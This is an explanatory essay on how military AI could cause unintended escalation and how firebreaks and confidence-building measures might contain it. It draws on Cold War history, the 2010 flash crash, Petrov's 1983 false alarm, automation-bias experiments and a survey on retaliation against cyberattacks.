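# Confidence-building measures and escalation firebreaks for AI in military systems

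## Escalation, firebreaks and confidence-building measures

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into drones, early warning, cyber operations and the software that advises commanders. Some security researchers worry that these uses could start or widen a war that no government chose. Two of the remedies they discuss, firebreaks and confidence-building measures (CBMs), come from the Cold War. A firebreak is a widely recognised line between kinds of conflict, such as conventional and nuclear war, that makes leaders hesitate before going further. A CBM is a step, usually voluntary, that uses communication, transparency, observation or agreed conduct to make unintended war less likely.

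A hypothetical incident shows where firebreaks and confidence-building measures would each apply. A navy sends an uncrewed patrol vessel into waters that a neighbouring state also claims. The vessel steers itself and can open fire, and its radio link to shore has failed. When a coastguard ship from the neighbouring state comes close, the patrol vessel fires and kills two of the crew. The neighbour's ministers cannot tell whether someone ordered the shot, or whether the software failed or worked as programmed. The government that owns the vessel does not know either, and may not for hours. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the notes of a workshop on the subject, starts from a similar scene, with Chinese and American uncrewed systems crowded into the South China Sea.

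Human crews can create the same doubt, since no government has perfect control over its captains and pilots. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that autonomous systems (machines that, once activated, select some of their own actions) make the doubt worse because their actions may not match any human's intention. A firebreak would help in the hours after the shooting. If both governments see a wide gap between a shot at a coastguard ship and an air strike on a naval base, the injured side has a recognised point at which to stop escalating. A CBM might have kept the ships apart, or given the owner a trusted channel for saying that nobody had ordered the attack.

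### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Parties to a conflict can disagree about whether an act is escalation. Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues (2008) stress in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study from the American research institute RAND, that more violence counts as escalation only if at least one party believes the conflict has changed in kind. In 1995 NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

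The same study sorts escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to benefit. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, but it miscalculated. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected. The remedy is deterrence, which means convincing the other side that crossing the line will do it too much harm or bring it too little benefit.

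Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. When United Nations forces drove north into Korea in late 1950, American leaders had considered the chance that China would intervene and dismissed it. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the message had not got through. Historians long thought that the line China would not let those forces cross was the Yalu river, on its border, but later research in Chinese records suggested that it was the 38th parallel, much further south. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because the side that crosses the line does not know it is doing so. Someone has to tell it where the line is, and governments are often reluctant to do that when it would reveal a weakness.

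Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months. The remedy is for a state to manage its own forces through clear rules of engagement, training and reliable command. This classification of escalation is still in use. In an interview published as Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, uses nearly the same three categories for the ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear war.

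The patrol vessel's shot could fall into any of the three categories. An admiral may have ordered it. The government may have considered an armed patrol to be routine, while its neighbour saw an armed robot in those waters as a provocation and sent the coastguard to confront it. Or a sensor may have misidentified a searchlight as a weapon. Each case calls for a different response, and the neighbour may have to respond before it knows which one occurred.

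Some scholars think the danger of unintended war is exaggerated. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that history provides few examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which machines start a war by themselves. It is a weaker response to the London case, where leaders authorised everything that followed the mistake, but the mistake helped shape what they authorised.

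### Kahn's ladder

The standard picture of escalation comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist whose book *On Escalation* (1965) describes a confrontation between two nuclear superpowers as a ladder of 44 rungs. Low rungs include a "Show of Force", and higher ones include "Barely Nuclear War" and a "Civilian Devastation Attack". More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons.

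Lo, Ng and Lo (2022), in *Reconstructing the Ladder*, identify two claims in the metaphor of an escalation ladder. The first is that conflict moves in steps, so leaders neither jump from peace to total war nor choose any intensity they like. The second is that a state may be strong on some steps and weak on others. Strategists say a state has escalation dominance when it can raise the fight to a level where its opponent has no good response. Morgan and colleagues think true dominance is rare, since even weak opponents can usually find some way to increase the stronger state's losses.

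The ladder has well-known faults. The order of its rungs is often unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is worse than using poison gas on a military target. Morgan and colleagues add that governments do stumble into escalation, whereas nobody falls up a ladder, and they prefer the image of crossing a steep ravine with the worst outcome at the bottom. Peczeli (2025) similarly argues that Cold War models were linear and mostly vertical, while conflicts now spread across regions and domains, and that firebreaks are diminishing. In this literature, a domain is a setting or kind of warfare that people treat as distinct, such as cyber, conventional or nuclear.

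Lo and colleagues point out that Kahn described the rungs of his escalation ladder at length but never explained how a rung comes into being or disappears. This is the ladder's most serious omission for firebreaks, because a firebreak is in effect an unusually wide gap between two rungs. Without an account of what keeps that gap wide, no one can use the ladder to judge whether a firebreak will hold.

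### Why some limits hold

Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of bargaining, argued that limits in war tend to hold at differences of kind, which both sides can recognise without talking, and to give way at differences of degree. A rule against crossing a river, for example, is more likely to hold than a rule against advancing "too far", because both sides can see where the river is.

Schelling draws much of his evidence from the Korean War. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that the United States never bombed airbases in China during the Chinese phase of that war. The tacit rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to start from North Korea, so aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The gesture had almost no military significance, but it kept both sides within a visible limit.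 Nationality can mark a similar limit. Sending a single company of American infantry would look like a greater act of participation in someone else's war than supplying billions of dollars' worth of ammunition and fuel.

Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Their destructive power does not fully explain why nobody has used them in war since 1945, because by the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons with lower yields than the largest conventional explosives. Some American leaders wanted to treat nuclear weapons like conventional ones. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the distinction false in 1953 and spoke of removing the taboo, and President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

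The reply that prevailed was that once an army has used one small nuclear weapon, it has no natural stopping point before using a slightly larger one. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon designed to kill by radiation with less damage to buildings, objected to it for this reason. They argued that commanders would be tempted to use it because it did less damage, and that using it would blur the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war.

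The convention grew stronger the longer it lasted. When President Johnson said in 1964 that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", he also noted that no nation had used a nuclear weapon in nineteen years. Schelling reads this record as an investment that grows each year, so that more would be lost by breaking it. The Soviet Union took part in the convention without admitting it. Throughout the 1960s it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war bound to go nuclear.

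It is uncertain how much can be concluded from this history. Schelling himself allowed that luck may explain part of the record, and he said we do not know whether the tradition could have recovered from a single breach. The long non-use of nuclear weapons is also only one case, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a firebreak could form around a newer weapon.

Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, compares thresholds by their place on the escalation ladder and their strength, which vary separately. Long precedent, agreed definitions, penalties and acts that everyone can see make a threshold stronger. Some thresholds concern means, such as the use of nuclear weapons and possibly the use of uncrewed rather than crewed systems. Others concern effects, such as harm to civilians or the invasion of a country. Retaliation depends only on the damage done under a purely effects-based logic,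 while under a means-based logic the weapon matters even when the damage is the same. Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested the two logics in a 2019 survey experiment. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public attitudes, the experiment found less support for retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects.

### Confidence-building measures

A firebreak restrains leaders who understand their situation, but it does much less to restrain a government that has misread its rival. CBMs were developed in response to that problem. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that they might go to war, but wanted any war to be a deliberate choice. They set up a hotline in 1963 and in 1972 signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on the conduct of their warships.

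Horowitz and Scharre take their classification from Marie-France Desjardins, who divides CBMs into four types:

- information-sharing and communication;
- inspections and observers;
- "rules of the road" for military operations;
- limits on military readiness and operations.

For the patrol vessel, the first type might mean advance notice of its arrival and a telephone call afterwards. Under the second, officers from the neighbouring navy could watch a demonstration of how the vessel reacts when another ship approaches. A rule of the road could set a minimum distance between vessels, or forbid the patrol vessel to fire unless someone fires on it first. A limit on operations could keep armed uncrewed vessels out of the disputed waters.

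Arms control goes further than CBMs, covering agreements to forgo or limit the development, possession or use of a weapon. An arms control treaty might ban armed uncrewed vessels, while a CBM would let both navies keep their fleets and change what each knows about the other's. The distinction is not sharp, since a limit on operations resembles a limit on use, and Schelling was willing to call the unspoken build-up of conventional forces in Europe a form of arms control. But much of the appeal of CBMs for AI comes from their more modest aims, because governments that would never give up a promising weapon may still agree to disclose its location.

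Confidence-building measures became a formal category in 1975, when 35 states, from both Cold War blocs and outside them, adopted the *Helsinki Final Act* at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Act's document on these measures addressed the danger that states lacking "clear and timely information" would misjudge each other's military activities. Participants undertook, on "a voluntary basis", to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and to state the purpose, forces, area and expected dates. They would also invite foreign observers, though the host decided how many came and what they could do.

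The worry behind this was that a large exercise looks much like preparation for a surprise attack, as Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in an article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the conference's successor. The record was modest. Between 1975 and 1986, he reports, states announced 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions.

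The Stockholm Document of 1986 went much further. It doubled the notice period to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. It required states to admit observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more, and it barred exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the state had announced them over a year ahead. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, and the suspected state had to let inspectors in within 36 hours.

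That improvement came after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy, and Richter concludes that CBMs could grow once the political will was there. It is therefore not certain whether the stricter measures produced trust or resulted from it. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins (2004) warned against pursuing CBMs uncritically and argued that their supporters had oversold the idea.

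### What militaries use AI for

The Helsinki measures concerned troops and tanks, which an observer can count. AI is harder to define. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term for machines doing tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. Most current interest is in machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than the missile. *Trust by Design*, a publication on AI in military applications, describes it as permeating defence from policy to execution on the ground.

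Four uses of military AI matter most for escalation. Decision-support systems give commanders assessments, targets or options and leave the decision to them. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or other evidence should count against it. Targeting software identifies objects, such as vehicles or missile launchers, in images and other sensor data, often with a confidence score. It is a kind of decision support if a person approves each target, and an autonomous weapon if the machine goes on to attack without that approval.

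The third use is in autonomous vehicles. When Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021, drones had already been involved in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, and they were concerned about what would happen as drones became more autonomous. The last use is in cyber operations, where AI can search a rival's networks for weaknesses or monitor one's own for intruders.

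Much of the machinery of nuclear forces has run automatically since the 1960s, but Horowitz describes the evidence on how militaries will add newer AI to it as "nascent, at best". Claims about how AI affects nuclear stability therefore rest mostly on reasoning and on analogy with older systems.

### How the two remedies fit together

Firebreaks mainly slow deliberate escalation, while CBMs address misreading and accidents. Research on applying CBMs to military AI is recent. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that dialogue modelled on Cold War practice could help states learn how AI changes the implicit rules of warfare before they find out in combat, but that the Cold War measures would need adapting. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre listed specific measures and the drawbacks of each.

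Firebreaks and CBMs depend partly on each other. A firebreak works only if someone notices it and has time to hesitate, and Horowitz counts the "sidestepping of human firebreaks" among the risks that other researchers attribute to AI. A CBM in which states agree to keep people in certain decisions would preserve that time. CBMs can also help create firebreaks. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrict the use of firearms along their disputed Himalayan border. The agreements did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but the soldiers mostly fought without guns, and Horowitz and Scharre judge that the norm probably kept deaths down.

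## How military AI could start or widen a war by mistake

Horowitz and Scharre describe several ways in which military AI could start a conflict that no government wanted. Some begin with a malfunction, such as a patrol vessel mistaking a searchlight for a weapon. Others could happen even if every machine works as its designers intended. The evidence comes from older automation, financial markets, and experiments on people who take advice from software.

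### Combat faster than human control

Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", for the point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to direct. Competition could push armed forces towards it. If one side automates part of its force and reacts sooner, the other may start to lose engagements before its officers can respond, and so hand the same decisions to machines even if the officers would rather keep them. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions, but faster. Once both sides have automated, a misidentified aircraft can trigger an automatic response, and that response another, before anyone in authority knows that something has gone wrong.

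A limited version of this has existed for decades. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that warships have air defences with an automatic mode because a crew cannot react in time to several incoming missiles. He expected the area under machine control to grow, but guessed that anything like hyperwar was 30 or 40 years away. He expected it much sooner in cyberspace. Software has improved quickly since the interview.

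The "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010 is the usual example of algorithms producing a result that none of their owners wanted. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied it trade by trade in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, absorbed some of the contracts at first and later sold as well. Volume soared, which made the program sell faster. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes before.

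Then the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010) told a US Senate committee that the price rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. By 3:08 pm it was nearly back where it had started. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The selling program had followed its instructions, and the damage came from its interaction with other firms' programs. Two navies' drones could escalate an encounter in a similar way if each followed a reasonable rule, such as closing in on any vessel that approaches.

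The analogy with a stock market crash understates the danger of war. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but battlefields have no such fail-safe, as Scharre noted in Foreign Policy (2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that the circuit breakers regulators added for individual shares after 2010 could be a model for military AI. But a government can build a pause only into its own forces, and if its rival does not pause too, the rival may get a chance to attack while those forces are held back. Deaths in war also cannot be reversed the way a fall in share prices can.

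In another way, the analogy exaggerates how fast a war could escalate. Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, and Scharre thinks an exchange of missile salvos would last several hours and a ground invasion at least days. Leaders would therefore have little time to react, but more than traders had. Cyberspace is the exception, since Russian cyberattacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. A "flash war" seems most plausible there, or between armed machines that are already close together.

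### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

Machine-learning systems have few examples of war to learn from. A system may do well in trials, sometimes better than people, and its operators may come to rely on it. It can then fail badly when it meets something missing from its training data, such as a new tactic or a deliberate deception. If it labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, commanders may respond to an attack that is not happening. Horowitz and Scharre compare such systems to self-driving cars, which may be safer than human drivers in some settings but make fatal mistakes in situations a person would handle easily.

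This problem is worst in nuclear early warning. Nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a system on simulated ones. Horowitz adds that an adversary might hack or deceive the system. It would also be very hard to check. Engineers can test a self-driving car on a road, but they have no comparable way to test a system's estimate that a surprise attack is 70% likely.

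The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called VRYAN, in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents on the information they brought in, so they filed reports even when they had found nothing, and the system ran on bogus data.

### Rigid rules and lost radio links

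Governments often give forces in disputed areas conflicting orders, such as Horowitz and Scharre's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A captain can interpret such an order and decide on the spot to let an insult pass. If a machine follows fixed rules, someone has to decide in advance what it will do when, for example, another ship comes within 200 metres, and nobody can foresee every case. In an unforeseen case, the machine still applies the rule, committing its government to an act it would not have chosen. Even a nonviolent act, such as crossing a border, can inflame a dispute, and the other side may not know whether anyone ordered it.

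Autonomous weapons could also keep fighting after a ceasefire. One reason to make a vehicle autonomous is to let it continue its mission without a radio link, but without that link its controllers cannot call it back. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire while several armed drones are out of contact, and one of the drones sinks a ship two hours later. The side that lost the ship may decide that the ceasefire offer was a trick, and the truce may collapse. British and American troops similarly fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments' envoys had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

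### Testing cut short

If a government expects its rival to field a new system soon, it has a reason to shorten its own tests. The rival sees the early deployment and shortens its tests too, so the expectation can come true even if it was wrong at first. *AI and International Stability* calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no arms race in AI, but that the perception of one could lead competitors to deploy unsafe systems.

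There is little historical evidence that rushing a badly tested weapon into use can start or widen a war. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. They also cite Germany's spending in the Second World War on jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. These examples show haste and wasted money, but in neither did a badly tested weapon start or widen a war.

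Militaries also have reason to be cautious about adopting AI, because they want their weapons to work. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. He expects the most danger when a system is good enough to generate enthusiasm but still has serious faults. Shared testing standards are one proposed remedy.

### Strength that is harder to judge

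Satellite images can show how many ships and missile silos a country has, but not whether the software inside a ship has improved. As more of a military's strength depends on software, governments become more likely to misjudge who would win a war. A government that overrates its own forces may refuse a compromise and end up in a war it loses. Leaders may also take more risks if they believe that most of their losses will be machines rather than people.

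Overestimating a rival's AI is also dangerous, especially for nuclear powers. A state might believe that its rival's AI can track its mobile missile launchers well enough for the rival to destroy them in a first strike. Horowitz doubts this will be practical soon, because launchers can move while targeting data is being sent to the weapons, and an attacker would have to find launchers scattered across a large country all at once. Scharre agrees, but worries that a state that merely feels vulnerable may build more weapons, or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. He thinks China's nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American advances in drones, satellites and other systems.

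### False alarms and Stanislav Petrov

How far to believe an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the warning system is. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Over a million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other 999,900 days it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, which is 9%. As a formula:

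P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

The table repeats the calculation for other chances of attack, and for a system with a tenth as many false alarms.

| Chance of attack on a given day | Alarm is right (false alarms on 0.1% of days) | Alarm is right (false alarms on 0.01% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |

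Detecting every attack instead of 99% would barely change these numbers, but cutting false alarms changes them a great deal. The first column matters even more, because leaders who already expect an attack have reason to believe an alarm they would dismiss in quiet times. So anything that makes a rival look more aggressive than it is, such as a shot from an autonomous patrol vessel, makes the next false alarm more dangerous.

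The best-known false alarm came in September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile, then four more. He had very little time to decide whether the warning was real. It made no sense to him that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the system, which was new. He called the early-warning radar stations, which had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack.

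Petrov's reasoning fits the calculation well. He already thought an attack of that kind was improbable, assumed that a new system would produce more false alarms, and looked for a second source of evidence. In the illustration, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, a second sensor of the same quality would raise the probability of a real attack from 9% to 99% if it also reported one, and lower it to 0.1% if it did not. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. Two AI systems that learned from the same simulated attacks might well make the same mistake.

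The 1983 system did not use machine learning. Horowitz worries that a country that trusts AI warnings completely might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them. Even if it kept them, they might no longer question the machine.

### Whether people overrule the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

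People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people see its limits as they learn more. Changing an answer is a loose measure of overconfidence, since people who did so were sometimes following good advice.

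In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the shape of the wings and tail.

| Response to AI advice | West Point cadets | Public |
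|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but they were no better at accepting good advice. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

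The study cannot show that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and the public 52%, which is little better than guessing, so many members of the public may not have been trying very hard. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when AI tools were much less familiar. Once the analysis separated cadets from the public, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which fits poorly with the curve in the earlier study.

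The task was also very different from duty in a bunker at night, since the participants were students looking at pictures of aircraft. The experiment could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning. The high rate of rejected advice is hard to interpret because some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

Senior officers do not seem to defer to AI blindly either, at least in their survey answers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, varying the system's features. They trusted it more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight.

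Accidents have happened both when people trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Operating practice at the time favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading.

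### How AI could make crises safer

The Vincennes case is a good argument for putting more AI into crisis decisions. Tired, frightened or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes, and Horowitz argues that algorithms might prevent some of them. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders longer to think, reducing the pressure to strike first on a false warning. Better analysis of intelligence could also help governments judge their rivals' strength more accurately, countering the danger that hidden software leads them to misjudge it.

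Scharre opposes using AI to predict attacks but suggests training a system to generate arguments that an alarm is false. For example, someone might have loaded a training tape by mistake, or the "missile" could be a research rocket. A watch officer can check each possibility without having to trust the system's judgment.

AI does not necessarily give commanders more time to deliberate, because they can use the time it saves to act sooner. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Kahn and colleagues, this helped the United States to attack thousands of targets in a short period. That war was already under way, and leaders in a crisis might use the extra time to deliberate, but the software does not ensure that they will.

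Horowitz concludes that the optimists and the pessimists may each be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. By this reasoning, AI threatens stability most in the early period, but too much distrust can also be dangerous if officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

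### What more capable AI changes

Some of the 2021 argument is out of date. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems had "no ability to understand broad guidance" and lacked common sense. Language models now follow loosely worded instructions and take account of context, and they could readily explain why five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. When an interviewer asked Scharre whether such systems might have judged as well as Petrov did, he answered "They might, maybe", and said the question was how reliably they would do so. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises.

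This weakens the argument about rigid rules, at least for machines that run such models. Cheap drones may keep following simple rules for years. A system that interprets its orders also creates a new problem, because its commander can no longer predict what it will do by reading its rules.

Failures in unfamiliar conditions should become rarer as systems improve, but people may become worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

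The remaining dangers would exist even if the machines were highly capable. Faster and better machines increase the pressure to hand decisions to them. A drone without a radio link cannot receive news of a ceasefire, however intelligent it is, and if it accepted that news from any source, the enemy could easily disarm it with a false report. Rapid progress may help with testing, since Horowitz expects that systems would then spend less time in the dangerous stage when they are promising but not yet reliable. But it also gives governments more reason to fear falling behind, and makes estimates of a rival's strength go out of date sooner.

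## Why a cyberattack provokes less retaliation than a bomb that does the same damage

An accident or a false warning widens a conflict only if the injured government retaliates. How hard it retaliates may depend on how much harm it suffered, or on what kind of weapon caused it. Suppose a foreign state wrecks an American power plant and kills thousands of people, either with an airstrike or by breaking into the plant's control software. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Schneider asked whether Americans would want the same retaliation in both cases.

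### Effects and means in American policy

American officials generally reasoned that a cyberattack should draw the same response as a bomb that does the same damage. In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that a cyberattack counts as a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would. Kreps and Das discuss this "notion of equivalence" in *Warring from the virtual to the real*. In 2013 a Defense Department task force similarly advised that military force was an appropriate response to a cyberattack. The department's 2015 cyber strategy kept every form of retaliation available, and the Obama administration promised "proportional responses".

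Judging cyberattacks by their effects has practical advantages. Sorting them by kind is hard because an intruder copying a power company's files may look much like one about to shut the company down. A contributor to an Atlantic Council discussion of cyber escalation notes that often only the operator's intent separates the two. The victim can at least observe the damage. A rule based on effects also stops an attacker from escaping punishment by using software instead of aircraft.

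Under an effects-based logic, equally damaging attacks should draw equal support for retaliation. Under a means-based logic, support should also depend on how the damage was done, and people may care about both. If only effects matter, an American threat to bomb a country that blacks out American cities is believable, but a cyber operation that does more damage than planned could start a shooting war. If the means matter too, cyber operations carry less risk of war and are harder to deter.

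Few real cyberattacks have done much physical damage, so when a government did not respond by bombing anyone, the historical record cannot settle whether it held back because the damage was small or because the attack was a cyberattack. An experiment can separate these explanations by varying the weapon while holding the damage constant.

### The experiment

Kreps and Schneider described their survey in early 2018 for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure and then said what kind of retaliation they would support. Schneider (2018) sets out nine scenarios in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, all of them attacks on a power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, causing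 economic loss, deaths or nuclear fallout.

When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents would retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. If only the effects of an attack mattered, the three figures should have been the same. Schneider, as quoted by the Hoover Institution, also finds significantly less support for retaliation against a cyberattack even when it does as much financial damage as an airstrike.

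These percentages are imprecise. If the researchers divided the sample evenly among nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attack has a margin of error of about 12.5 points either way. The general finding is better supported because it combines data from the scenarios, and Kreps and Schneider report that it is statistically significant. The 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attack could easily be due to chance. That is a little surprising, given how much importance strategists attach to the nuclear firebreak, but a question about airstrikes is a poor test of it.

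People who do paid tasks online are not representative of the country. This affects the level of support for retaliation more than the comparison between weapons, because similar people read every version of the scenario.

Kreps and Schneider conclude that Americans would regard a nuclear counterattack as excessive. Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202* that many respondents would not endorse even a digital counterattack after a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange, since it depends more on the internet than its adversaries do.

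### Why people might hold back

Respondents' explanations in their own words showed that cyberattacks affected them differently from physical ones. Kreps and Schneider offer several possible reasons. A hacker will always be harder to identify than whoever launched a missile. The harm also comes later, because people may die days after a power grid or water supply fails. And an attack without bombs or bullets may be less frightening.

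They also suggest that Americans may not yet have been able to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 11 September 2001. The cyberattacks Americans knew about had interfered with elections, disrupted financial transactions or taken down websites. If respondents doubted that hacking could kill thousands of people, part of the gap between 42% and 55% may come from the damage they pictured rather than the damage the scenario described. In that case, the results would be weaker evidence against the effects-based view than the raw numbers suggest.

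How long a firebreak would last depends on what explains the restraint. Slow harm and uncertain culprits are fairly stable features of cyberattacks, so restraint based on them could survive a disaster. But if people hold back because they have trouble imagining a deadly cyberattack, their restraint might disappear the first time one killed a large number of people.

### Restraint makes threats less believable

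A firebreak between cyber and physical attack would be useful in a crisis because two governments could damage each other's networks with less pressure at home to begin bombing. But the same reluctance to retaliate also makes a cyberattack harder to deter, because a threat of punishment works only if the attacker expects the victim to carry it out.

Kreps and Schneider wrote their 2018 account amid rumours that the Trump administration was about to threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack on water or energy systems. The argument for the threat was that defences could not stop every intrusion, so only the promise of a terrible punishment could prevent a serious attack. Kreps and Schneider replied that the threat would be credible only if Americans widely supported it, and their respondents did not. They compared this to the Cold War, when some American policymakers feared that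 Moscow would not believe the United States would fight for Paris at the risk of New York. Washington publicly committed itself in advance, and a nuclear threat against hackers would need a similar commitment to overcome the public's hesitation.

The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear posture and cyber threats* argues that a British threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack is not credible, and that making it weakens the rest of Britain's deterrent.

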